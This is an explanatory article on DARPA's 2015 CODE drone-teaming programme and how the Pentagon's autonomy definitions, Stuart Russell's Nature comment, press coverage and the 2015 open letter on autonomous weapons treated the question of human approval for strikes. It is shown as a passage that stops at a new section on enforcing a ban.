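# DARPA's CODE programme in the 2015 debate over autonomous weapons

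## What was CODE, and what counted as an autonomous weapon in 2015?

CODE, short for Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment, was a US military research programme to write software that would let a group of drones find and attack targets together under one human supervisor, even over poor radio links. It came up in the 2015 debate about banning autonomous weapons because the AI researcher Stuart Russell named it in *Nature* that May as a sign of such weapons to come, and because software built for poor radio links raises the question of who decides on an attack when the aircraft can't reach the supervisor.

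The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran CODE, short for Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment. A "denied environment" is airspace where an enemy can shoot at aircraft or jam their radios. DARPA asked industry for proposals in April 2014. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014) described the aim as getting "surveillance and attack" drones to cooperate despite jamming. The trade site ExecutiveGov put the programme's potential value at $54 million over three phases, from late 2014 to the end of 2018. When the 2015 debate began, CODE was in its first phase, with flight tests still to come.

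### One person, six aircraft

Most military drones of the time needed a dedicated pilot, a sensor operator and many analysts, all working over a constant radio link, according to DARPA's *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015). This announcement, published on 21 January 2015, first presented the programme's aims to a wider public. Flying six such drones at once took at least a dozen people, not counting the analysts. The arrangement was expensive, and it depended on a radio link that an enemy would try to break. DARPA wanted one person to command six or more aircraft at once.

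DARPA wanted modular software that the military could add cheaply to drones it already owned, and that would keep working when bandwidth was limited or the link dropped out. Commanders could then combine drones with different strengths, such as one with a better camera and another with missiles. They had previously relied on a single drone that did everything, and DARPA called the loss of such a drone "potentially catastrophic". ExecutiveGov listed some of the more modest tasks DARPA had in mind, such as several drones locating a target together or helping a damaged drone navigate.

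The January announcement accompanied a special notice, DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)* (2015), which invited companies and researchers to apply for two meetings planned for that March. One would cover the software architecture, and the other would cover technologies for later demonstrations. DARPA was seeking help with a system that did not yet exist, and the announcement mostly describes it using "would" and "aims to".

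### Who would approve an attack

DARPA described the planned division of work between aircraft and supervisor in a single sentence of the announcement. Taken apart, it goes like this:

1. The aircraft continuously assess their own condition and their surroundings.
2. They send the supervisor a recommendation for what the team should do.
3. The supervisor approves it, refuses it, or tells the team to collect more data.

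On its own, this describes a system in which the team waits for a person's approval. But in the next sentence DARPA wrote that the aircraft "would find targets and engage them as appropriate under established rules of engagement". ("Engage" means attack in military usage, and rules of engagement are the orders that set out when forces may fire.) DARPA did not explain how the two sentences fit together. The "action" that a supervisor approves could be a strike on one particular vehicle, or it could be a whole mission, such as searching a valley and destroying any missile launcher there, with the rules of engagement governing everything after the approval.

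DARPA also did not say what the aircraft would do if the link failed after they had sent a recommendation but before the supervisor had answered. They might hold fire, attack only targets the supervisor had already approved, or follow the rules of engagement. This is a large gap for a programme promoted mainly for its ability to work through jamming, although a meeting invitation would not be expected to include a fail-safe specification.

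Jean-Charles Ledé, the programme manager, gave the description of CODE that people remembered. "Just as wolves hunt in coordinated packs with minimal communication," he said, CODE aircraft would work together to hunt down and attack targets, "all under the command of a single human mission supervisor". The comparison conflates two radio links, one among the aircraft and one between the aircraft and their supervisor. It fits the first, because DARPA wanted aircraft that could cooperate on little bandwidth, but wolves have no equivalent of the human supervisor. A reader could therefore take the sentence as describing either a pack that hunts on its own or aircraft under human command.

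DARPA's programme page, *CODE*, shows that the agency had attacks in mind as well as reconnaissance. It lists plans to develop concepts for "CODE-enabled strike missions" and test them in simulation. It also repeats that a supervisor would approve or disapprove team actions.

In June 2016, too late for the 2015 debate, DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air* (2016) partly explained how approval would work. It described a prototype control station where a commander could circle a few aircraft on a screen, say "This is Group 1", circle part of the map and tell Group 1 to search it. The software would divide up the search and give the group's old tasks to the remaining aircraft. It would then either carry out the new plan directly or wait for approval, "depending on pre-set mission rules". DARPA's example is a search, so it is not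 evidence that the software would have fired without approval. But for at least some plans, waiting for approval was a setting that someone could change.

### The Pentagon's definitions

States had no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon in 2015. The US military had its own, in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which Ashton Carter signed in November 2012 as deputy secretary of defense. Mark Gubrud (2015), a critic of such weapons writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, set out its key terms that April:

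- An *autonomous* weapon system is one that, after someone has switched it on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator".
- A *semi-autonomous* weapon system is one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected.
- *Target selection* is the "determination that an individual target or a specific group of targets" should come under attack.

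These definitions depend on whether a person or the weapon selects the target, not on how intelligent the weapon is. As Gubrud pointed out, a weapon that selects its own targets is autonomous even if a person is watching and could override it. A semi-autonomous weapon may search for, detect, identify, rank and fire on targets as long as a person selected them, and the person may do so before the weapon starts searching.

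A weapon's classification determined how it was approved. The Department of Defense let semi-autonomous weapons go through the ordinary approval process. Weapons that chose their own targets under human supervision could also use that process, but only if they defended manned bases or vehicles against sudden attacks and did not target people. So could autonomous systems that used non-lethal means, such as electronic jamming, against equipment. Anything else needed the agreement of two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary could waive most of that review in an urgent military need. The directive therefore required extra review for some autonomous weapons but did not ban them, although many people at the time thought it did. Gubrud cited as an example a *Wired* headline promising that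 a human would always decide when a robot kills.

One paragraph of the Department of Defense's directive bears directly on CODE. It required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned aircraft to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they would not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The department had considered lost links from the start. A week after the directive was issued, the Federation of American Scientists quoted its list of possible causes of failure, which includes "communications degradation" along with human error and enemy cyber attacks.

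People in this debate often speak of the "loop" instead, meaning the cycle of decisions that ends in an action. Paul Scharre, a principal author of the directive, explained the terms to diplomats in Geneva in April 2015, in *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. With a human *in the loop*, the machine waits for a person to act before it continues. With a human *on the loop*, it continues without waiting, but the person can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene. Scharre asked the diplomats to apply these terms to one task at a time, since a self-driving car may change lanes on its own while its passenger still chooses the destination. A drone could likewise fly and search with nobody in the loop and still need a person's approval to attack.

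The two sets of terms match only roughly. For choosing targets, "in the loop" corresponds to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous class. "On the loop" falls within its autonomous class, because a weapon that doesn't wait for human approval needs no further intervention, even if someone is watching.

### Applying the definitions to CODE

Suppose a supervisor sends six CODE aircraft to look for mobile missile launchers. They find one and recommend an attack, and the supervisor approves. A human is in the loop, so the weapon is semi-autonomous. But suppose the link drops before the supervisor can answer. Under the 2012 directive, the aircraft must not attack the launcher, because no operator has selected it. The aircraft could attack it if the supervisor had selected that specific launcher before take-off.

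A supervisor's order before take-off to attack "the launchers in that valley" would be a hard, intermediate case. The definitions don't make clear whether those launchers are a "specific target group", or whether an operator may select targets by type, location or behaviour. This was Gubrud's main complaint. If a loose enough description counts as selection, a weapon can do all the searching for targets itself and still be classed as semi-autonomous. His example was the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which the Pentagon classed as semi-autonomous. Its maker's video showed the missile searching for an enemy fleet and identifying one ship to attack while out of contact with any human.

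Gubrud also doubted that an approval step is much of a safeguard by itself. If a weapon needs a person only to say "Go", engineers could easily remove that requirement, and an operator who approves the machine's choices without scrutiny is not in meaningful control. Gubrud called such systems "nearly autonomous" and wanted standards for them, including an encrypted record of each human decision and the data behind it. This concern applies to CODE because DARPA proposed to automate nearly everything up to the recommendation.

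Scharre's Geneva talk did not mention CODE, but it included a point on the other side. Asking a person to authorise an attack on a newly found target takes little bandwidth, about what a 1990s dial-up modem could carry, according to the version CNAS published. Software that needs little bandwidth can therefore help keep a human in the loop under jamming, when a drone that needs constant video would lose its operator. Scharre added that militaries might want autonomous weapons if they had no communications at all and still wanted to hunt moving targets. DARPA's announcement mentioned disrupted communications and "highly mobile targets", which puts CODE uncomfortably close to that case.

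Judging by the January 2015 text, CODE seems better labelled semi-autonomous, because DARPA described a supervisor who approves the team's actions and the department's own policy covered loss of the communications link. But the label depended on what counted as an "action", how loosely an operator could describe a target, and a policy to which three officials could approve exceptions, so it could have changed with little change to the software.

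### The directive now in force

The Department of Defense replaced the 2012 directive with *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023 and is the latest publicly known version. The central definition barely changed. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text drops "human" before "operator" but defines an operator as a person.

On 5 June 2026 the White House ordered a further update to the autonomous weapons policy within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that (*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary to ask whether such a quick rewrite would weaken the safeguards, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Just Security still described the update as pending in late July, and no new version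 appears to have become public by early December 2026, though the department may have issued one without publishing it.

The old misreading has survived too. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* carried a Defense Department statement that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". Four years earlier, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, had pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the directive does not require a human in the loop and that the phrase never appears in the department's policy. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to the software that commands weapons and chooses their targets. Under that definition, the question would be whether the CODE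 software itself, as well as the armed drones running it, counted as an autonomous weapon.

### The treaty talks and the groups seeking a ban

Governments were discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Their second meeting on "lethal autonomous weapons systems" opened in Geneva in April 2015, and disputes over what the phrase meant continued throughout the talks. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, still found no agreed international definition. According to *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026), states were due back in Geneva that November to deliberate on what might become the basis of a legal instrument.

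The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups, pressed those governments for a ban. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, hosted an open letter in which AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons.

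## How did Russell and the press describe CODE, and were they right?

Newspapers repeated DARPA's comparison with wolves within two days. In *Pentagon Agency Wants Drones to Hunt in Packs, like Wolves*, published in the *Washington Post* on 23 January, Lamothe (2015) quoted Ledé's sentence in full, including its reference to a single human supervisor. The headline used the wolf comparison but omitted the supervisor. Lamothe explained that DARPA wanted drones to work under electronic attack and with fewer people, but did not mention that the supervisor could approve or refuse what the drones proposed. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cracking the Collaborative Autonomy CODE* repeated the quotation.

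Popular Science's *DARPA Wants Drones To Hunt In Packs* had a similar headline, but the story was more careful. It explained that the supervisor would decide whether to accept the drones' recommendations. The work would be more like playing a strategy game, in which a player assigns tasks to units, than using a flight simulator. The article described six drones per person as a modest goal, since the US Navy had already shown one sailor controlling 13 robotic patrol boats.

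Neither Lamothe nor Popular Science called CODE an autonomous weapon, and neither discussed what the drones would do if they couldn't reach the supervisor. Their January 2015 coverage presented CODE as a way to save labour, with a slightly sinister comparison of the drones to wolves.

### Russell's comment in *Nature*

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, described CODE differently four months later. In "Take a stand on AI weapons", a comment published in *Nature* on 28 May 2015, he asked AI researchers to decide whether they supported or opposed lethal autonomous weapons, as physicists had had to decide about nuclear weapons. He argued that doing nothing was a vote for letting development continue.

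Russell's definition of autonomous weapons was close to the Pentagon's. He wrote that they "select and engage targets without human intervention" and become lethal when the targets include people. This would include an armed quadcopter that searches a city for enemy fighters, but not a cruise missile or a remotely piloted drone for which humans make all the targeting decisions.

Russell thought engineers already had the parts and only needed to combine them. Self-driving cars could find their way through streets, and DeepMind's game-playing system DQN had learned something like human tactics. Together these could support "urban search-and-destroy missions". Russell also objected that a machine told to kill anyone showing "threatening behaviour" would be choosing whom to kill, which could violate human dignity. He predicted that this technology would eventually lead to millions of tiny armed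 drones, against which people would have no defence.

Russell cited two DARPA programmes, CODE and Fast Lightweight Autonomy (FLA), as evidence that governments were moving towards lethal autonomous weapons. He said the programmes "foreshadow planned uses" of such weapons. FLA aimed to fly small drones through cluttered spaces, including the insides of buildings, at up to 20 metres per second without operator steering or GPS waypoints.

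FLA is the weaker example. Its quadcopters carried no weapons and did not look for targets, and DARPA proposed them for scouting dangerous buildings. Daniel Lee and Vijay Kumar, who worked on the project at the University of Pennsylvania, described their part as basic research with uses in search and rescue. Russell later accepted that FLA was not purely a weapons project, but still thought builders of autonomous weapons would want fast indoor flight. He was right, but much other robotics research would also be useful to them.

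DARPA included attacks in CODE from the start, so no one had to imagine how it could become a weapon. But CODE fits Russell's worst case, in which millions of miniature drones hunt people, less well than FLA does. DARPA wanted to upgrade the military's existing aircraft, and the intended targets were mobile equipment on land and at sea.

### A quotation without a known source

Russell wrote that CODE aimed to develop teams of autonomous aircraft that would carry out "all steps of a strike mission — find, fix, track, target, engage, assess" where enemy jamming made communication with a human commander impossible. The six verbs are the US military's usual list of the stages of an attack. To "fix" a target is to determine its position, and to "assess" is to check the damage afterwards.

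The quotation marks suggest that the phrase comes from a DARPA document, but it is unclear which one. It does not appear in DARPA's January 2015 announcement or the accompanying special notice. It is also missing from the CODE entry in *Advanced Aerospace Systems* (2014), a DARPA budget request to Congress, and from Military & Aerospace Electronics' summary of the April 2014 call for proposals. The full call for proposals is the most likely source, since DARPA used it to tell companies what to build, but this is unconfirmed.

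Russell's list of tasks was fair. The exact wording matters little, because DARPA said nearly the same thing elsewhere. Ledé compared the aircraft to wolves and said they would "find, track, identify and engage targets". In the 2014 budget request, DARPA proposed to spread sensing, communication and "kinetic" effects (attacks that physically destroy something) across small aircraft, make them more autonomous, and shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it.

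The rest of the sentence is harder to defend. Russell left out the supervisor, whom DARPA had put in command of the whole team in its January 2015 announcement. He also described communication as impossible, while DARPA wrote of limited bandwidth and disruptions and was designing for a supervisor with a very poor connection. DARPA's instructions to developers allowed for a link of up to 50 kilobits per second to the commander. A rough photograph of a vehicle takes 10 to 20 kilobytes, or 80 to 160 kilobits, so a link at full rate could carry one every two to three seconds.

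The phrase "planned uses" also went further than the evidence. DARPA's published wording was loose enough to permit drones to attack without approval, and a reader worried about autonomous weapons could reasonably object to that, but DARPA had published no plan for such attacks.

Russell could have strengthened the case by mentioning that DARPA counted cruise missiles among the unmanned aircraft that CODE covered, and complained that existing missiles could not adapt when the situation changed. Russell's definition excluded cruise missiles, presumably because a person picks the target before launch. A cruise missile that can adapt, perhaps by turning towards something it has found on the way, fits that exclusion less clearly.

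### The reports that followed

Most reporters covering Russell's comment left out either CODE or his reason for naming it. Griffin (2015), in the *Independent* article *Robots will 'become lethal' and leave us 'absolutely defenceless', leading professor warns*, opened by saying that the US government was developing "highly-advanced killer robots". Griffin attributed this to Russell but never named CODE, FLA or any other programme, so readers could not check it. Russell had made a prediction, writing that two research programmes foreshadowed such weapons. The *Independent* also ran a picture of the Terminator with a caption that put autonomous killing machines 20 to 30 years away, although the article's opening sentence was in the present tense. Years later, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Russell complained that Terminator pictures led the public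 to take the whole subject for science fiction.

*Wired UK* did better, naming CODE and reporting that the programme was not specifically meant to produce lethal autonomous aircraft. This was accurate about DARPA's stated purpose but didn't address Russell's point about what the software would make possible.

*AI expert*, an article on the trade site eeNews Europe, named both programmes. It defined lethal autonomous weapons as ones that operate without any human control, then replaced Russell's description of CODE, which mentioned jamming, with DARPA's language about groups of aircraft under "a single human commander's supervision". Without the mention of jamming, a reader would struggle to see why a programme with a human commander foreshadows such weapons.

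The Verge's *The debate on lethal robots is starting too late* raised an objection that applies to CODE, though it didn't mention the programme. It argued that human judgement in drone warfare was already badly compromised. Drone crews, it said, acted on orders from elsewhere, often based on phone data and algorithmic rules, and a US strike had recently killed two hostages by mistake even though people were at the controls throughout. It concluded that "in practice, the person pulling the trigger is just another part of the machine." If that is right, a supervisor who approves CODE's recommendations offers less protection than the word "supervisor" suggests, though one who can refuse a strike may still prevent a bad one.

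Griffin, The Verge and eeNews Europe quoted no response from DARPA.

### If the link fails before the supervisor answers

Russell's and DARPA's descriptions of CODE differ in one situation. Suppose again that a team of CODE aircraft finds a mobile missile launcher and recommends an attack, but jamming cuts the link before the supervisor replies. The aircraft could do one of three things.

The aircraft could hold fire, as the 2012 directive required of a semi-autonomous weapon in this situation. They might keep watching the launcher while one of them flies back to relay the question to the supervisor. DARPA's *Advanced Aerospace Systems* (2016), a later budget request, lists relays among the techniques that CODE's developers were working on, so teamwork between aircraft could help restore the supervisor's control. But while the aircraft hold fire, the launcher may fire or drive away, which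 is the military argument for the alternatives.

The aircraft could instead leave the launcher alone and attack a target the supervisor had approved earlier, such as a radar site. The weapon would still be semi-autonomous because a person had selected the target. This would remain true if an enemy shot down the drone assigned to the radar and another drone took over. DARPA planned software for this kind of reassignment.

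A supervisor's approval can become outdated before the drones attack. A bus may have parked beside the radar since the supervisor last saw it. If the approved target is a vehicle, such as a launcher, the software also has to determine whether the launcher in view is the one the supervisor picked or a similar one. If it gets this wrong, the drones will destroy something that nobody selected. The weapon would probably still count as semi-autonomous, because the Pentagon's definition depends on what a weapon is "intended" to attack.

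The aircraft could instead attack the new launcher without an answer from the supervisor. That would make the weapon autonomous under the 2012 definition, which the 2023 directive kept, and the Pentagon could have approved it only through senior review. Asking first would not change this, because an unanswered recommendation is not a human selection. The classification would be disputable only if the supervisor had approved a whole group of launchers beforehand.

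DARPA's own material supported more than one reading. Its programme page, *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment*, said the supervisor would direct "any mission changes", which seems to include attacking an unexpected launcher. In a May 2016 video of the control screen, an operator tells one group of drones to search an area and destroy the anti-aircraft guns in it. The operator confirms what the drones have found, and the software then proposes a strike on what it rates as 90 per cent likely to be an air-defence missile system. It displays a photograph and an estimate of the surrounding damage, with a hospital just outside the affected area. The attack goes ahead only when the operator clicks "Yes", so the original order did not authorise the strike by itself.

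A second video shows two teams of drones on their way to a missile site that a person has chosen. A "critical pop-up target", one that was not in the plan, appears, and one team turns to attack it. A human commander is supervising, but the drones do not request new permission. The commander could presumably call them off over a working link, but if the link were lost, this would become the third behaviour.

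Bradford Tousley, who ran the DARPA office responsible for both CODE and FLA, later came closest to answering Russell's concern. He insisted in an interview that the final decision belonged to humans, by which he meant that people would direct the mission. Whether a person had to authorise every target would depend on the rules of engagement, which might be looser in a war against a powerful enemy. He did not expect jamming to be everywhere all the time, and he wanted to keep at least a slow link to a person. He saw DARPA's job as showing what the technology could do, and expected commanders and policymakers to decide how much of it to use.

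Russell therefore overstated the case when he presented the third behaviour as the programme's aim, since DARPA had only left it open as an option. But the overstatement is smaller than DARPA's sentence about supervisors approving or disapproving would suggest.

### The flight tests

No CODE aircraft had flown when Russell wrote. By June 2016 the two competing teams had demonstrated the idea in simulation and had worked with DARPA to choose about 20 autonomous behaviours to develop (DARPA 2016). One idea was that a team of CODE aircraft could recruit others from friendly forces nearby, for example to replace losses.

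Lockheed Martin and Raytheon then led flight tests at China Lake in California, using small RQ-23 Tigershark drones. The software controlled direction, altitude, speed and sensors, according to DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018). DARPA chose Raytheon to finish the work.

The tests that bear most on Russell's description took place at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of trials with up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones, standing in for strike aircraft. A human commander gave them their objectives. The aircraft then searched for, located and "engaged" both planned and pop-up targets. They did this against simulated air defences, in scenarios without communications or GPS. When the link was poor or absent, the aircraft carried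 on "without live human direction".

That is close to what Russell had written three years earlier. If the aircraft chose and attacked pop-up targets with the link down, and nobody had approved those targets in advance, they were rehearsing the third behaviour. DARPA did not say whether the commander had authorised certain kinds of target before the link was lost, which could change that classification. It also did not describe any real weapons being fired. People still set the mission, but DARPA's account does not make clear what else they decided.

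In a final demonstration at Yuma in February 2019, six Tigersharks and as many as 14 virtual aircraft made four runs against virtual targets and threats. DARPA (2019) said that a drone that lost contact with its operator had previously gone back to its last programmed mission, but that a team using CODE could share information and respond to new targets or threats as they appeared. Scott Wierzbanowski, by then the programme manager, called cooperation in degraded conditions the hardest part of the programme.

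The demonstrations provide little evidence of how safely the software would handle a real attack. The Tigersharks had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft that DARPA wanted to equip, and the launchers were virtual, with no civilian vehicles parked nearby. DARPA did not report in either announcement how often the aircraft picked the wrong target. Tousley had already named testing as the greatest worry about such systems, and had conceded that a swarm able to carry out a mission might attack the wrong target.

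### The handover to the Navy

DARPA planned to end its part in CODE in 2019 and give the software to Naval Air Systems Command, which develops and supports the Navy's aircraft. Shephard Media's *The future of DARPA's CODE* reported strong interest from the armed forces and industry after the Yuma tests. The Navy had already built a library of the algorithms and a laboratory for testing them. Stephen Kracinovich, who directed autonomy strategy at the Navy's aircraft research centre, said the aim was to serve the whole Defense Department. He told DARPA that if the Army wanted CODE, the Navy would supply the software and a secure environment for developing it further.

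Ledé, who had moved to the Air Force Research Laboratory, said in the same announcement that the software could run on a crewed aircraft or a ground vehicle as easily as on a drone, and that users could write new tactics for each mission. The Navy therefore received a set of tools that each service could adapt to its own vehicles. Each service would have to settle, among other things, the rules for approving an attack.

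## What did the AI researchers' open letter argue, and did it rest on CODE?

The open letter that Russell helped launch two months after his *Nature* comment did not rest on CODE. It does not mention CODE or DARPA, or name any other programme, company or country, and its argument would be no weaker if CODE had never existed.

### How the letter came about

In April 2015 Russell spoke at the UN talks in Geneva as an invited AI expert. He hoped to appeal to governments' self-interest by warning that autonomous weapons would become cheap weapons of mass destruction. He recalled in Issues in Science and Technology that the talk made him "extremely popular" with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, "but not with the Americans and British". The AI researchers who wanted a treaty decided that presentations were not enough.

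Russell was one of the letter's main authors, according to Communications of the ACM (2015), a computing magazine. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, handled the press and later wrote in The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly* that he had "helped instigate" the letter. The Future of Life Institute hosted the text and verified signatures. Its co-founder Max Tegmark, a physicist, had used *AI Ethics in Nature* (June 2015) to point readers to Russell's comment, so the organisers presumably knew about CODE.

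Russell and Walsh announced the letter on 28 July 2015 in Buenos Aires, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). The first signatories included 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations, according to Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) published its own copy with a later count. The numbers grew as follows:

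| Date | AI and robotics researchers | Others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2015 | over 1,500 | – | Communications of the ACM |
| 29 July 2015 | over 1,700 | over 11,000 | Tegmark |
| 14 August 2015 | over 2,700 | – | The Conversation |
| Later, undated | 2,981 | 17,190 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
| Spring 2022 | 4,667 | nearly 27,000 | Issues in Science and Technology |

Among the letter's signatories, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak got much of the attention. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* gave little weight to the celebrities or to the text, which it called "a breezy, 437-word document". It gave more weight to the fact that nearly every major figure in AI had signed, including more than 50 Google engineers and researchers. Two signatories, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, had earlier told the magazine that fears of runaway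 AI were harming the field. The signatures are therefore decent evidence about what engineers could soon build, but weaker evidence about arms races and treaties, on which most AI researchers have no special expertise.

The letter committed its signatories to little. Russell told Communications of the ACM that a person could consistently argue for a ban while working on AI weapons, for example to defend a country against a larger enemy's AI attack.

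### The argument

The text of the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) is only four paragraphs long. Its main argument runs:

1. Autonomous weapons are feasible "within years, not decades", in practice if not in law.
2. If any major military power "pushes ahead" with AI weapons, a global arms race is "virtually inevitable".
3. Unlike nuclear weapons, they need no costly or rare raw materials, so all significant military powers could mass-produce them cheaply. They will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".
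4. They will then reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords, who could use them for assassinations or to kill a particular ethnic group.
5. A ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" should therefore prevent the race from starting.

The third step is the most important. Without it, the letter describes an arms race like those over tanks or submarines, which were dangerous and expensive but didn't give warlords submarines. Walsh called the end point of the race the letter's main argument. Russell told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that proliferation was the AI community's "principal argument" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

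Gubrud signed the letter but dismissed the threat from small actors as "James Bond cartoon fantasies". He worried about stockpiles held by the great powers, and for him the second step of the letter's argument was enough.

The first step was less obvious in 2015 than the letter made it sound. Russell recalled that Human Rights Watch and a group of Nobel Peace Prize winners then thought such weapons were 20 to 30 years away, while his colleagues in robotics told him "18 months, tops". Later events have fitted the roboticists' estimate better. In 2017 a Turkish manufacturer unveiled the Kargu, a small armed drone, and advertised it as capable of autonomous hits on human targets, although Turkey's ambassador later denied that it had ever been autonomous. But the race has been slower than the second step suggests. Russell told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that most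 people in AI were surprised by how slowly such weapons had arrived, and he attributed this partly to military caution about breaking the laws of war.

The letter also makes a shorter argument about the researchers themselves. Most of them did not want to build AI weapons, just as most chemists do not want to build chemical ones, and they feared that others would "tarnish their field" and provoke a public backlash against AI. Welsh (2015) replied in *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots* that if military work tarnishes a field, AI "was born tarnished", since Alan Turing did his codebreaking for the war effort.

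### What changed after the *Nature* comment

Russell's comment and the letter share a good deal of wording. Both use the phrase "feasible within years, not decades" and describe autonomous weapons as a third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms. The letter also uses Russell's definition, which excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones.

The *Nature* article and the open letter also share the example of an armed quadcopter. The letter changes its targets from enemy fighters in a city to "people meeting certain pre-defined criteria", who need not be fighters. That fits the letter's concern with dictators and ethnic killing.

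The predicted outcome changed too. Instead of describing millions of tiny drones, as Russell had, the letter compares autonomous weapons to Kalashnikovs, which shifts the emphasis to how cheap the weapons would be and who would get them. The letter also announced that thousands of researchers had decided where they stood, as Russell had asked them to do.

The open letter leaves out CODE and FLA, Russell's account of the existing technologies that engineers could combine, and his point about human dignity. Welsh listed other familiar objections that the letter omits: that robots cannot tell civilians from combatants, cannot judge whether an attack is worth the harm to bystanders, and cannot bear responsibility for it.

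Russell's later comments in Issues in Science and Technology may explain some of these cuts. He called the campaign's focus on accidental targeting "a strategic mistake" and wrote that arguments from morality and honour would not sway the governments that mattered. The letter is consistent with those views, though he was describing his own thinking over several years rather than how the letter was drafted.

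Neither Russell nor Walsh appears to have explained why the letter dropped CODE, so the reasons given here are inference. The simplest explanation is that the argument did not need it. Its second step is a conditional claim that if a major power pushes ahead, others will follow. Evidence that the United States was already pushing ahead would have made the warning more urgent, but it would also have been harder to reconcile with the letter's claim that the world could still prevent the race "from starting". There was also reason not to single out one country in a letter seeking a worldwide ban.

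CODE was a poor illustration of the third step because the aircraft that DARPA wanted to upgrade cost far more than a rifle. Russell told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that the proliferation argument applied particularly to small anti-personnel weapons, and that larger weapons, such as submarines and fighter aircraft, required different arguments.

Naming CODE would also have invited an argument about DARPA's intentions. A Popular Science article that supported a ban on autonomous weapons still found that critics who read such weapons into DARPA's requests for proposals were sometimes "uncomfortably close to conspiracy theory".

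On the day of the letter's launch, a radio interviewer asked Russell for an example of the technology already in use. He named sentry robots on the border between North and South Korea, according to WJCT's *Tech Experts Warn Of Artificial Intelligence Arms Race In Open Letter*. The robots could track a person two miles away and normally needed permission to fire, but had a switch for automatic mode. Russell could not have named CODE, because it had not flown. The sentries are an odd example for a letter about *offensive* weapons, though, since a gun that guards a border is defensive on most readings.

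The proposed ban might still have covered some uses of CODE, such as an attack on a newly found launcher after the aircraft lost contact with their supervisor. The dispute would then have been whether the supervisor's original orders amounted to meaningful human control.

### Would robots kill fewer civilians?

Evan Ackerman made the best-known case against the letter the same week, in an IEEE Spectrum article titled *We Should Not Ban 'Killer Robots,' and Here's Why*. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* quotes it at length. Ackerman thought nobody could stop armed robots from being built, so people should work on making them ethical. Soldiers follow rules about when they may fire, and a robot could use existing sensors to check many of the same facts, such as whether a person has a weapon, is pointing it at the robot, or has fired it. Ackerman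 compared this with self-driving cars, arguing that owners should let a car drive if it is even 5 per cent safer than they are, and that there might be a duty to build armed robots if they could reduce casualties.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, held a milder version of this view. Georgia Tech's *Ron Arkin Discusses Why a Ban on Warfighting Robots is Premature* (2015) quotes him as saying he is "not averse to a ban" but wants more research first, because such systems might harm fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

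Russell, Tegmark and Walsh answered Ackerman in the same magazine with *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons*. Russell had already addressed the point in his radio interview. He said engineers might or might not make robots better than soldiers at recognising legitimate targets, but even if they did, an arms race would put millions or billions of the devices on sale at very low prices. He later added that the accuracy argument assumes people would use autonomous weapons much as they use drones now. If different people used them, more often and against different targets, far more civilians could die.

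The comparison with cars fails because a safer car makes roughly the same journeys as the old one, while a cheaper weapon may be used in more wars. To take invented numbers, if a robot killed half as many bystanders per attack as a soldier does, but its low price led to four times as many attacks, twice as many bystanders would die. Russell's reply doesn't show that this would happen, and it doesn't refute Ackerman's claim about accuracy, but it does show that accuracy alone can't settle the matter.

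Ackerman's checks would also work better in some wars than others. A rifle is visible, but it may not be clear from sight whether its owner is a fighter or a frightened farmer. In *Autonomous weapons* (2015), the political scientist Heather Roff made this point by quoting Russell's remark that "'combatant' is not a visual category".

### Could a ban on cheap weapons hold?

Several critics argued that if autonomous weapons are as cheap and easy to make as the letter claims, the ban it calls for will be hard to enforce.

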